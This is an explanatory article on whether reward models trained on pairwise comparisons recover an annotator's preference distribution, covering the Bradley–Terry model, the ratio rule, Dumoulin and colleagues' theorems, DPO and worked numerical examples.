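# Does a reward model trained on pairwise preferences recover the annotator's preference distribution?

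## Pairwise comparisons, reward models and what recovery means

A reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that scores the outputs of an AI system. Developers train it on records of which of two outputs an annotator preferred, then use its scores to tune a generative model, such as the language model behind a chatbot. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces its fame to the release of ChatGPT. The annotator may be a person, another AI system or, in some experiments, a simulated agent.

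It is hard to say what quantity a reward model's scores estimate. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) argued that, if annotators choose by a certain rule, the trained score equals the logarithm of a probability distribution that governs their choices, up to an additive constant. On that view, a reward model recovers the annotator's preference distribution. Textbooks tend to be more cautious. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), differences between scores predict preferences, but a single score has no intrinsic probabilistic meaning.

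### From comparisons to scores

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes an early and influential version of the procedure, which used video clips instead of text. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. They picked the better clip, called the two equally good, or declined to compare them. The experimenters recorded a pick as full weight on the chosen clip and a tie as half on each, and they left out pairs that the contractor could not compare. They asked for comparisons because, in some domains, people found these easier than scoring a single clip.

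To compare language model outputs, an annotator reads a prompt and two or more responses to it. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had people rank between four and nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. Other interfaces offer a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with or without a tie in the middle. Lambert notes that developers have reduced even answers on an eight-point scale to binary labels before training. The individual record then no longer includes the strength of the preference, which can show up only in how often annotators choose A over B when the same or similar pairs are repeated.

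Such frequencies exist because labels vary. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes labels as judgments made under instructions and time pressure, on which two reasonable annotators may disagree. One annotator may also answer differently on different days. The natural quantity to model is therefore the comparison probability, the probability that one output is preferred to another.

The standard formula for it is the Bradley–Terry model. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in the late 1920s; Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Each item has a score r, and

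P(A ≻ B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Here A ≻ B means that the annotator prefers A to B, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The probability that the annotator prefers A is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.731 when A leads by one point and 0.953 when A leads by three. In the same way, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

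For a language model the score depends on a prompt x and a response y, so it becomes r(x, y). The usual construction takes an existing language model and adds a small layer that converts its internal state at the last token of the response into a single number. Training then adjusts the network's weights, written θ, so as to minimise

L(θ) = − average over D of log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ).

D is the dataset of comparisons, y⁺ is the response the annotator preferred, and y⁻ is the one they rejected; r depends on θ. The formula is the cross-entropy loss, which for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the label that occurred. The loss is 0.105 if that probability was 0.9, 0.693 if it was 0.5, and 2.303 if it was 0.1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes training a reward model as logistic regression on reward differences.

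Suppose annotators compare A and B many times and prefer A in a share w of the comparisons. If the model gives A the probability s, the average loss on the pair is −w log s − (1 − w) log(1 − s). Setting the derivative to zero shows that the loss is lowest at s = w. So with enough data the fitted probability matches the observed frequency, provided that one set of scores can match all the pairs at once. The difference between two scores is then the log-odds of the preference, log(w / (1 − w)), which is how Ouyang and colleagues describe their reward differences.

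The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely under the stated assumptions. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that Bradley–Terry scores are identifiable only up to an additive constant. With language models, the constant can differ between prompts because annotators compare responses to the same prompt. A score of 4 on one prompt and 2 on another is therefore no evidence that the first response is better. Developers set the constant by convention. Christiano and colleagues, for example, shifted their rewards to an average of zero.

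Once trained, the reward model takes the annotator's place. In reinforcement learning, the generative model produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm updates the generative model to raise its average score. Developers commonly subtract a penalty for drifting from the reference model, the pretrained generative model from which tuning starts. A simpler use is to draw several responses, score them and keep the highest-scoring one.

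### The ratio rule and the distribution behind it

The Bradley–Terry model is a formula for comparison probabilities based on scores, but it doesn't specify where the scores come from. It can also be fitted to chess games, whose results don't express preferences. To connect the model to the annotator, we need a choice rule, which is an assumption about how comparison probabilities arise from something in the annotator, such as a distribution or a utility.

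Dumoulin and colleagues start from the ratio rule, which also bears the name of the psychologist R. Duncan Luce. It posits a probability distribution p* over outputs such that

P(A ≻ B) = p*(A) / (p*(A) + p*(B)).

If p* gives A twice the probability of B, the annotator prefers A two times out of three. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by p*(A) turns it into 1 / (1 + p*(B)/p*(A)), and since p*(B)/p*(A) is e raised to the power log p*(B) − log p*(A), the result is

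P(A ≻ B) = σ(log p*(A) − log p*(B)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model with the score r = log p*. The core of the 2023 paper is the short step from here to a theorem about trained reward models.

The annotator's implicit preference distribution, p*, is the distribution over outputs that is assumed to generate the annotator's choices. Nobody observes it directly. For language, p* is conditional on the prompt, so each prompt x has its own distribution p*(y | x) over all possible responses y. Dumoulin and colleagues omit the prompt from their notation for simplicity, and the formulas below do the same.

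Luce's axiom suggests one reading of what it means for an annotator to have such a distribution. Hamilton and colleagues state it for choices from sets of any size: the probability of choosing an item from a small set equals its probability of being chosen from the full set, divided by the sum of those full-set probabilities over the members of the small set. On this reading, p*(A) is the probability that the annotator would pick A if offered every possible output at once. One could run that test with a handful of drinks but not with all possible replies to a prompt, where the only available evidence is comparisons of two or a few replies.

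A second account of the annotator gives the same formula without using a distribution over outputs. Suppose the annotator assigns each output a utility u, but random noise is added to both utilities in each comparison, and the annotator picks the output with the higher total. The noise terms are independent draws from a standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that statisticians use to model the largest of many random quantities. A wins whenever the noise on B exceeds the noise on A by less than u(A) − u(B). The difference between two such draws follows the logistic distribution, so A wins with probability σ(u(A) − u(B)), which is the Bradley–Terry formula. An annotator with u = log p* plus any constant produces the same comparison probabilities as one who follows the ratio rule with p*, so no number of comparisons could distinguish them.

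In the noisy-utility account, the fitted score measures utility in units of noise. In the more general version that Hamilton and colleagues derive, a factor α multiplies the difference in utilities and grows as the noise shrinks. A careful annotator with mild preferences and a careless one with strong preferences can therefore make identical choices. The formula also depends on the shape of the noise, and Gaussian noise leads to the Thurstone–Mosteller model instead, although in practice the two fitted models are usually very similar.

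Developers have not always used the plain ratio rule either. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the human answers at random, reasoning that people keep making mistakes however large the difference in reward. The probability that the human chooses A over B is then 0.05 + 0.9 σ(r(A) − r(B)), which never exceeds 0.95. Whether real annotators follow the ratio rule is an empirical question with its own literature in psychology.

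### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and an annotator follows the ratio rule with p* = 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Comparison | Comparison probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.667 | 2 to 1 | 0.693 |
| B over C | 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75 | 3 to 1 | 1.099 |
| A over C | 0.6 / 0.7 = 0.857 | 6 to 1 | 1.792 |

The odds multiply along the chain from A to B to C, so the log-odds add (0.693 + 1.099 = 1.792). This holds for every Bradley–Terry model. The statistician I. J. Good showed in 1955 that the converse is also true. If odds multiply in this way for every triple, the Bradley–Terry formula follows. Hamilton and colleagues reproduce his derivation.

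Because of this additivity, the comparisons of A with B and of B with C determine the model's prediction for A against C. This is convenient, but it also limits the preferences the model can represent. If the annotator preferred A to C only 75% of the time and the other two rows stayed the same, no three scores could reproduce the table.

Recovering the distribution from the scores means raising e to each score and dividing each result by their total. If C has the score 0, B has 1.099 and A has 1.792. The exponentials for C, B and A are then 1, 3 and 6, and dividing by their total, 10, gives the original probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. A reward model that scores A, B and C at 5, 4.307 and 3.208 gives the same probabilities, because the constant added to every score cancels in the division. This calculation turns any three scores into a distribution, even those of an annotator who has no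 distribution over responses in any psychological sense, so the result is not evidence that the annotator had one.

### Three things to recover

"Recovering the annotator's preferences" can mean recovering the order of the outputs, the comparison probabilities or the distribution p*. The example shows why each of these requires more than the one before.

A score function orders the three responses correctly if it scores A above B and B above C. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 do this, but they imply that the annotator prefers A to B with probability 0.731, B to C with 0.731 and A to C with 0.881, and all three figures are wrong. Scores of 300, 200 and 100 also give the right order, but they imply that every choice is practically certain. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) defines a score function's accuracy by order alone, as the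 probability that it orders a randomly drawn pair the same way as the target scores. A reward model can therefore be 100% accurate and still be badly wrong about how divided or hesitant annotators are. This would do no harm if the model were used only to keep the best of several responses. It matters more in reinforcement learning, which weighs the size of the score differences against the penalty for drift.

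If a Bradley–Terry model's comparison probabilities are correct, its ranking of the outputs is too, because the output that wins more than half the time has the higher score. The probabilities also give the degree of preference, and checking them requires a calibration test. Among pairs where the model gives one output a 0.75 probability of winning, annotators should prefer that output about three times in four. Pukdee and colleagues call these probabilities the conditional preference distribution. It differs from p*, which is a distribution over all the outputs, because it covers only the two possible verdicts on a given pair.

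Recovering the distribution requires still more information. Someone who knows p*, and knows that the annotator follows the ratio rule, can calculate every comparison probability. Calculating p* from the comparison probabilities also requires knowing the rule. Suppose a second annotator's distribution over A, B and C is 0.783, 0.196 and 0.022, in the proportions 36 : 9 : 1, but this annotator chooses in proportion to the square roots of these numbers. The square roots are in the ratio 6 : 3 : 1, so the comparison probabilities are 0.667, 0.75 and 0.857, the same as in the table. A reward model trained on either annotator's labels ends up with the same scores. Converting those scores into a distribution gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which is correct for the first annotator but not the second. Dumoulin and colleagues point out that different assumptions about the choice process can fit the same observed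 preferences.

There are three main answers to what a reward model recovers. Dumoulin and colleagues hold that, with enough comparisons from an annotator who follows the ratio rule, the reward becomes log p* up to a constant, so the model has learned the distribution itself. A rival answer is that, although the mathematics is correct, comparisons determine at most the comparison probabilities, and any particular p* comes from the assumed choice rule. According to Pukdee and colleagues, a reward model learns a summary of the comparison probabilities in its data, the closest approximation that Bradley–Terry scores can give, whether or not any distribution or utility underlies the labels.

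## The view that a reward model learns the annotator's distribution

Developers usually describe the two stages of training a language model in different terms. In pretraining, the model is a probability distribution over text, and training raises the probability of text that people have written. In preference tuning, the same network becomes a "policy" that should earn a high reward. Dumoulin and colleagues proposed describing both stages in terms of probability, in a paper posted in November 2023 and published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024. They treat learning from comparisons as density estimation, which means estimating a probability distribution from data. They see one advantage in requiring developers to state how they think annotators choose.

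Density estimation normally starts from samples from the distribution being estimated. Comparisons are harder to use because the outputs being compared come from another source, and the winners are not samples from p* either. Suppose the annotator in the worked example, with p* = 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for A, B and C, sees each of the three possible pairs equally often. A wins 50.8% of the comparisons, B 36.1% and C 13.1%. A generative model that imitated the winners would therefore learn a flatter distribution than p*. Fitting Bradley–Terry scores avoids this distortion if the annotator follows the ratio rule.

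### The loss as an average divergence

The argument begins by separating the choice of pairs from the annotator's preferences. Let q(A, B) be the probability of sampling the pair A, B for comparison. The pair is often two independent outputs of the reference model. As before, w is the annotator's probability of preferring A to B, and s is the reward model's estimate of w. The probability that the pair is sampled and the annotator prefers A is then q(A, B) · w, and the probability that it is sampled and the annotator prefers B is q(A, B) · (1 − w).

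With unlimited data, the cross-entropy loss becomes an average over pairs from q:

loss = average over q of [ −w log s − (1 − w) log(1 − s) ].

Adding and subtracting the same terms in w splits the bracket into H(w) + KL(w ‖ s), where

H(w) = −w log w − (1 − w) log(1 − w),

KL(w ‖ s) = w log(w / s) + (1 − w) log((1 − w) / (1 − s)).

H(w) is the entropy of the verdict, which measures how unpredictable the annotator is on that pair. It does not depend on the reward model, so training cannot change it. KL(w ‖ s) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when s = w and positive otherwise. Minimising the loss therefore minimises the average divergence between the annotator's comparison probabilities and the model's.

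The entropy and divergence parts of the loss can differ greatly in size. If the three pairs in the worked example are equally frequent, a reward model with exactly the right scores has an average loss of 0.536, all of it entropy. The scores 3, 2 and 1, which give the right order but the wrong probabilities, have a loss of 0.541. The difference of 0.005 is the average divergence, the only part of the loss that reflects the error in the scores.

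Nothing in this step depends on the ratio rule. Pukdee and colleagues prove the same decomposition for comparisons from any source.

### Theorem 1 and its proof

Theorem 1 adds the ratio rule. Let p* be a probability distribution over a set S of outputs, let q give positive probability to every pair from S, and suppose the annotator applies that rule to p*. Then the average divergence reaches its global minimum when

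e^(r(x)) ∝ p*(x) for every x in S.

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Taking logarithms gives r(x) = log p*(x) plus a constant.

The proof rests on a lemma about any two score functions, χ and ω. The average divergence between their comparison probabilities cannot fall below zero, and it equals zero only if the probabilities agree on every pair that q can supply:

e^(χ(A)) / (e^(χ(A)) + e^(χ(B))) = e^(ω(A)) / (e^(ω(A)) + e^(ω(B))).

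Cross-multiplying and cancelling the term that appears on both sides leaves χ(A) + ω(B) = χ(B) + ω(A), or

χ(A) − ω(A) = χ(B) − ω(B).

The left side depends only on A and the right side only on B. Since the equation holds for every pair, the difference χ − ω must have the same value, C, for every output. Conversely, two scores that differ by a constant give the same comparison probabilities, so the divergence is zero. Theorem 1 follows by setting χ = log p* and ω = r.

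Dumoulin and colleagues state the lemma for injective score functions, which never give two outputs the same score. This condition would exclude an annotator who is indifferent between two outputs, but the proof never uses it. The requirement that every pair have positive probability is also stronger than necessary, because comparing every other output with one fixed output B in the last equation is enough to show that the difference is constant. When the outputs form a continuum, a zero average guarantees agreement only on almost all pairs, but if the scores are continuous, it guarantees agreement on every pair.

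Under the theorem's ideal conditions, the learned reward does not depend on how the pairs are sampled. Pairs drawn uniformly and pairs drawn from the reference model lead to the same reward, up to a constant, as long as both methods can supply every pair. Developers often alternate between collecting comparisons and tuning the generative model, which changes the source of the pairs but, under these conditions, not the target reward.

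Those conditions are demanding. The annotator must choose according to the ratio rule, and all the labels must come from a single p*. Dumoulin and colleagues call the rule a reasonable hypothesis and note that psychologists have used it to model rational decision-makers. The reward model must also be flexible enough to represent log p*. A network that is small, or that cannot detect some feature the annotator cares about, may be unable to bring the divergence to zero with any weights.

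The condition on pairs is easy to meet in theory, since a typical language model gives every possible text some positive probability. But that probability can be so small that no real dataset will ever contain the text. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming unlimited data. It also describes the global minimum of the loss, which gradient descent, the usual training method, may not reach. Dumoulin and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

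### Recovering a distribution from a simulated annotator

To demonstrate the theorem, they simulated an annotator whose options were numbers between −10 and 10. The annotator's p* was a mixture of two normal distributions, truncated at the ends of the interval:

p*(x) = 2/5 · N(mean −2.5, standard deviation 0.25) + 3/5 · N(mean 2.5, standard deviation 1).

A graph of p* has a tall, narrow hump on the left and a lower, broader one on the right. The left hump peaks at a density of 0.638 and the right at 0.239. By the ratio rule, the annotator prefers −2.5 to 2.5 with probability 0.727, even though the right hump contains more of the total probability. Each comparison depends on the density at two points, so the reward model has to learn the width of each hump from many comparisons across it.

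The experimenters drew 32,768 pairs uniformly from the interval and used the ratio rule to generate a random verdict on each. They then trained a neural network with four hidden layers of 64 units for 8,192 steps. The network took a number as input and returned a score. Its training data contained only the pairs and the verdicts, with no samples from p* or values of its density.

After training, they raised e to the network's scores and divided by the approximate total over the interval. The resulting curve reproduced both humps of p*. A second plot, without the division, shows a constant offset between the learned curve and the target, as the theorem predicts. They judged the match by eye from these plots. They summarize the result as "your reward model secretly learns the annotator's implicit preference distribution", a play on the title of an earlier paper. They add in a footnote that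 the annotator must follow the ratio rule.

Theorem 1 leaves open whether an ordinary network, trained by gradient descent on a finite number of noisy labels, will get close to the minimum. The experiment shows that one did in this case, though the sample was large for a one-dimensional problem. But the experimenters generated the labels with the same formula that the reward model used to fit them, so the result confirms the mathematics for a simulated annotator and does not test whether people choose according to that formula.

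### A generative model as its own reward

A reward model that has learned log p* up to a constant cannot by itself produce outputs with the probabilities in p*. Converting its scores to probabilities requires the total of e^(r(x)) over all outputs. This total is easy to approximate when the outputs are points on an interval, but not when they are all the possible responses to a prompt. According to *Beyond RLHF* (2025), which develops the same view of preference tuning, sampling from the distribution a reward model defines is computationally intractable in general.

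Dumoulin and colleagues point to a way round this. Instead of training a separate scoring network, a developer can define the reward as the log-probability that a generative model π gives to the output:

r(x) = log π(x).

A language model computes the probability of a response by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, and the probabilities of all complete responses add up to 1. If the annotator follows the ratio rule, the lemma gives log p*(x) = log π(x) + C at the global minimum, or p*(x) = e^C · π(x). Summing both sides over all responses gives 1 = e^C, so C = 0 and π = p*. The fitted generative model is then the estimate of p*, and the developer can sample from it directly.

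In the worked example, many sets of scores fit the comparisons equally well, but a generative model's log-probabilities must be −0.511, −1.204 and −2.303, the logarithms of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) had proposed this method six months earlier in *Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models*, under the name Inclusive Learning From Human Feedback. They wanted a model that preserves the whole distribution of responses a population prefers, because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate on the most popular response. They demonstrated the method on one prompt with two possible responses, −1 and 1. The pretrained model gave response 1 a probability of 0.23, and the target was one third.

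Xu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the pretrained model did not reach the correct probability at any setting they tried. With a weak penalty, the model gave the more popular response almost every time. A strong penalty kept the probability near its pretrained value of 0.23, which was also incorrect. When they instead trained a model directly on comparisons, using its own log-probability as the reward, it learned the correct probability. This experiment was also a simulation, on about the smallest problem possible.

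Reinforcement learning would fail to reproduce p* even with a perfect reward model. If r = log p*, the policy with the highest average reward always gives the output with the highest p*, so in the worked example it answers A every time. Whether a reward model has learned p* is therefore a separate question from whether the tuned language model reproduces it.

A change to the objective can bring the two together. Adding the policy's entropy to its average reward gives

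average of log p*(x) under π + H(π) = −KL(π ‖ p*),

which is highest when π = p*. *Beyond RLHF* contains a method based on this identity, along with a toy comparison on random distributions over ten tokens. As the number of comparisons grew, the error of the entropy-corrected method went towards zero, while that of standard reinforcement learning from human feedback levelled off above zero.

Matching p* is worthwhile only if p* describes good behavior for the generative model. Dumoulin and colleagues write that log-probability is the right reward for someone who believes that the implicit preference distribution is the ideal generative model.

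### A wider family of choice rules

Because annotators may not follow the ratio rule exactly, Dumoulin and colleagues extend the result to a family of choice rules, which they call preference behavior distribution equations. In this family, the annotator's score for an output depends on its probability p(x) and on two further functions, f and g:

Ω(x) = f(x) · log p(x) + g(x), with f(x) > 0 for every x,

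P(A ≻ B) = σ(Ω(A) − Ω(B)).

The function f controls how strongly a difference in log-probability affects the choice, and it may vary from one output to another. The function g adds or subtracts an amount that does not depend on p. Setting f = 1 and g = 0 gives the ratio rule. For the annotator in the previous section who chose in proportion to the square roots of the probabilities, f = 1/2 and g = 0.

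Two other members of the family matter for language models. The first has f(x) = 1 / (length of x), which compensates for the low probabilities of long texts, since each further token multiplies in another number below 1. The second has f = β and g = −β log π_ref, where π_ref is the reference model and β is a positive number that the developer chooses. It corresponds to direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. An annotator with the DPO functions would judge how much more probable an output is under p than under the reference model.

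Theorem 2 concerns a generative model π that the developer fits with the same f and g as the annotator's. At the global minimum of the average divergence, π(x) = p*(x) for every x. The lemma again supplies the first step, since the annotator's score and the model's can differ only by a constant:

f(x) log p*(x) + g(x) = f(x) log π(x) + g(x) + C.

The g terms cancel. Dividing by f(x) and taking exponentials gives

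p*(x) = π(x) · e^(C / f(x)).

Both p* and π must sum to 1 over all outputs. If C were positive, every factor e^(C / f(x)) would exceed 1, because f is positive, and the right side would sum to more than 1. If C were negative, every factor would be below 1, and the right side would sum to less than 1. So C = 0, and the two distributions are the same.

The constant must be zero even when f varies between outputs. For example, let A, B and C have lengths of 1, 2 and 4 tokens, let f be 1 divided by the length, and let p* be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 as before. Lowering all three scores by 0.5 would leave every comparison probability unchanged. But the values of π would then be 0.364, 0.110 and 0.014, which sum to 0.488, so no generative model can have them. This argument relies on f being positive for every output. If f were negative for some outputs, a nonzero constant would raise some values of π and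 lower others, and the total could still be 1.

Every member of the family produces comparison probabilities of the Bradley–Terry form, with Ω as the score, so the log-odds still add along a chain of outputs. No choice of f and g can represent an annotator who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Members differ in how the score relates to the distribution. The theorem also covers only the cross-entropy loss. Several related tuning methods use other losses, and Dumoulin and colleagues leave their analysis to future work.

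Theorem 2 requires the developer to know f and g. The developer chooses these functions for the model, but they may not match the annotator's. Dumoulin and colleagues call an unintended mismatch "annotator misspecification" and show that it can produce badly tuned models.

### Later attempts to estimate the distribution

Later work still aims to recover a distribution but changes the assumptions. *Beyond RLHF* assumes that an ideal language model generates the preferences, with the annotator choosing between responses in proportion to that model's probabilities raised to a power γ. This corresponds to f = γ and g = 0. Under further assumptions, among them that the developer's candidate models include the ideal one, the fitted model's error falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons. Developers choose γ, typically between 0 and 1, and nobody measures it from annotators.

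The methods derived from these assumptions also did well on practical tasks. In a summarisation test with a 6.9-billion-parameter language model, the method that directly fits the preference probabilities beat human-written reference summaries 59.0% of the time, compared with 55.6% for DPO, with GPT-4 as the judge. This is evidence that the objective is useful, but it is little evidence about whether the method recovers the preference distribution, because nobody knows the ideal distribution for real summaries and a win rate does not measure the distance to it.

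A group in Helsinki has approached the problem through expert elicitation, the practice of turning an expert's opinions into a probability distribution. The expert judges which of two possibilities is more likely, so the unknown distribution represents the expert's beliefs rather than preferences. *Preferential Normalizing Flows* (Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami, 2024) fits a normalizing flow, a type of generative model whose probabilities always sum to 1, to comparisons and rankings. The follow-up, *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami, 2025), uses a diffusion model and needs only pairwise comparisons.

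The follow-up tested simulated experts with beliefs in 2 to 16 dimensions, asking for 1,000 comparisons per dimension. It measured error by how far probability has to move to turn the estimate into the target. On a two-dimensional target shaped like a pair of crescents, the new method cut the error from the earlier method's 1.29 to 0.44. In 16 dimensions, the error fell only from 5.50 to 5.00. As in the one-dimensional demonstration, the simulated experts were built to follow the Bradley–Terry model.

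In a test without a simulated expert, Mikkola and colleagues asked the language model Claude 3 Haiku to make 220 comparisons of Californian houses, each described by eight features. The belief estimated from its answers resembled real housing data in several respects, such as the distributions of median income and average number of rooms. This is encouraging, since Claude's answers did not come from the formula the method assumes. But nobody knows what distribution, if any, governed those answers, so the comparison cannot show whether a difference between the estimate and the housing data comes from an error in the method or from a mistaken belief on Claude's part.

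The Helsinki papers also show how much the recovery depends on the annotator's inconsistency. If an expert always picked the more probable option, the choices would reveal only the order of the options, and Mikkola and colleagues prove that such choices fit any distribution with the same order equally well. Noisy choices also reveal how far apart the options are, but only relative to the noise, as in the noisy-utility account. Mikkola and colleagues therefore state that identifying the distribution exactly requires knowing both the type and the level of the noise. Theorem 1 assumes the ratio rule, which specifies both.

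## The view that comparisons leave the distribution undetermined

Unlimited comparisons from one annotator would reveal every comparison probability, and therefore the difference between any two scores. A critic can accept this and Theorems 1 and 2 but still deny that the comparisons reveal a distribution. Both theorems assume a choice rule that links the scores to p*. The comparisons do not supply that rule, and a different rule would give a different distribution from the same scores.

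### One set of comparisons, many distributions

In the worked example, the scores 1.792, 1.099 and 0 for A, B and C fit the comparison probabilities of 0.667, 0.75 and 0.857 exactly. Suppose the annotator's rule belongs to the family that Dumoulin and colleagues describe, in which the score is Ω(x) = f(x) · log p*(x) + g(x). Solving for p* gives

p*(x) = exp( (Ω(x) + C − g(x)) / f(x) ).

Raising the constant C raises p* for every output, so with finitely many outputs, exactly one value of C makes p* sum to 1. Each choice of f and g therefore gives one distribution, and all of these distributions fit the comparisons perfectly.

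| Assumed choice rule | f | g | p*(A) | p*(B) | p*(C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio rule | 1 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| Double sensitivity to log-probability | 2 | 0 | 0.473 | 0.334 | 0.193 |
| Length-normalised, with lengths of 1, 2 and 4 tokens | 1/length | 0 | 0.828 | 0.171 | 0.0004 |
| Improvement over a reference model with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 | 1 | −log π_ref | 0.286 | 0.429 | 0.286 |

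With f = 2, the annotator reacts twice as strongly to a difference in log-probability, so smaller differences explain the same choices and the distribution is flatter. In the last row, dividing each response's probability under p* by its probability under the reference model gives 2.86 for A, 1.43 for B and 0.48 for C, again in the ratio 6 : 3 : 1. B is the most probable response there, even though A wins both its comparisons.

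If g can be any function, the comparisons rule out no distribution that gives every output some probability. For example, if p* is 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the reverse of the ratio-rule answer, and g is 3.584, 1.792 and 0, then the scores are 1.281, 0.588 and −0.511, and their differences are the same as before. But this example does little to support the objection, because the annotator's choices depend almost entirely on g and hardly at all on p*. The objection has force only where someone could reasonably believe in a rival to the ratio rule.

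A weaker version of this view sets g to zero and leaves f as an unknown constant. The candidates are then all the powers of the ratio-rule distribution, rescaled to sum to 1. They all put the responses in the same order, and in each the gap in log-probability between B and C is 1.585 times the gap between A and B. They differ in how often a generative model that matched p* would give each response. The probability of A can be anything between one third and 1.

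### Length

A language model that writes only long texts still gives each of them a very low probability. Dumoulin and colleagues point out that, as a result, an annotator who applied the ratio rule to the model's probabilities would usually prefer a short sentence to a long one, even though the model's samples are long.

They measured the effect with language models trained on the One Billion Word Benchmark, a standard collection of sentences. One model, trained only on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens, served as the p* of a simulated annotator. Another, trained on sentences of any length below 50 tokens, generated the sentences for the annotator to compare. Under the ratio rule, the annotator preferred sentences of 20 tokens or fewer to sentences of 30 or more with an average probability of 0.97. Under the length-normalised rule, which raises each probability to the power 1/length before taking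 the ratio, that average fell to 0.05.

That experiment keeps the distribution fixed and changes the rule, whereas a developer knows the choices but not the distribution. Suppose a prompt has 10 acceptable replies of one token and 1,000 of two tokens, and an annotator is indifferent among them all. Under the ratio rule, all 1,010 replies are equally probable, so 1% of samples from p* are one-token replies. Under the length-normalised rule, each two-token reply's probability is the square of a one-token reply's, and 27% of samples are one-token replies. Under both rules, the annotator's choices split evenly on every pair.

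Dumoulin and colleagues consider the length-normalised rule more realistic. They argue that an annotator should not favour short texts merely because fewer of them exist, and they note that real feedback datasets show a slight preference for longer responses. This is evidence against applying the ratio rule to the probabilities of an ordinary language model. It is weaker evidence against the ratio rule itself, because comparisons only test a rule together with a distribution, and an annotator using the ratio rule would make the same choices if their p* gave each long reply a high enough probability.

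### What direct preference optimization returns

DPO shows how the same tuned model can have two interpretations. Its derivation starts from the usual goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is to maximise

average of r(x) under π − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The second term is the penalty for drifting from the reference model, and β sets its strength. The policy that maximises this expression is

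π(x) ∝ π_ref(x) · e^(r(x)/β).

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r(x) = β log(π(x) / π_ref(x)) plus a constant. DPO substitutes this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula, where the constant cancels:

P(A ≻ B) = σ( β log(π(A) / π_ref(A)) − β log(π(B) / π_ref(B)) ).

The developer can now fit π directly to the comparisons. At the global minimum of the loss, the model's score matches the annotator's up to a constant. If the annotator's score is β log(p*(x) / π_ref(x)), annotator and model share a rule, and Theorem 2 gives π = p*. If the annotator follows the ratio rule instead, the score is log p*(x), and so

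log p*(x) = β log π(x) − β log π_ref(x) + C.

Rearranging gives

π(x) ∝ π_ref(x) · p*(x)^(1/β).

The tuned model is then a product of two distributions, the reference model and a power of the annotator's.

Suppose the reference model gives A, B and C the probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and β = 1. The comparisons are the same under both accounts of the annotator, so DPO produces the same model either way, with probabilities 0.286, 0.429 and 0.286. On one account these probabilities are p*, while on the other p* is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the tuned model's probabilities are p* multiplied by the reference probabilities and rescaled to sum to 1.

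With β = 2, the same comparisons lead to probabilities of 0.180, 0.381 and 0.440, and the most probable response is C, which loses both its comparisons. The annotator has not changed, so the tuned model can equal p* for at most one value of β. The derivation uses β to penalize drift, and nobody measured its value from an annotator.

Dumoulin and colleagues suggest that the annotator might follow the DPO rule if people take basic fluency for granted and express only relative improvements. That is plausible as a rough description, but the exact result requires the annotator to discount each response by exactly the right amount without knowing the reference model's probabilities.

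Simulations on numbers between −10 and 10 agreed with both derivations. DPO recovered p* when the annotator used the DPO rule. When the annotator used the ratio rule, DPO produced the predicted product at β = 1, 4 and 16. The experimenters chose each annotator's rule, so the simulations don't show which rule describes people.

A developer who trusts the ratio rule can also use a mismatch deliberately. Setting f = 1/α and g = (1 − 1/α) log π_ref in the model's rule leads to

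π(x) ∝ π_ref(x)^(1−α) · p*(x)^α,

a weighted geometric average of the two distributions. At α = 1/2 the example gives 0.310, 0.380 and 0.310, and at α = 1 it gives p* itself. Standard DPO has no such setting, because lowering β weakens the influence of the reference model but also pushes the tuned model towards answering A every time.

### The level and shape of the noise

In the noisy-utility account with u = log p*, the general formula is

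P(A ≻ B) = σ( (log p*(A) − log p*(B)) / s ),

where s is the scale of the noise. The ratio rule is the case s = 1, and an unknown s has the same effect as an unknown constant f.

In the extreme case of an annotator with no noise, rankings reveal only the order of the outputs. Mikkola and colleagues prove this by treating a ranking as a series of choices, first the best of all the options, then the best of those remaining, and so on. With Gumbel noise, the probability of choosing an option is e^(u/s) divided by the sum of e^(u/s) over the options still available, where u is an option's utility and s is the noise scale. As s approaches zero, this probability approaches 1 for the option with the highest utility. Applying any increasing function to the utilities keeps the same option on top at every step, so the observed ranking remains equally certain. For example, the distributions (0.6, 0.3,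 0.1), (0.35, 0.33, 0.32) and (0.98, 0.015, 0.005) over outputs A, B and C all give the ranking A, B, C.

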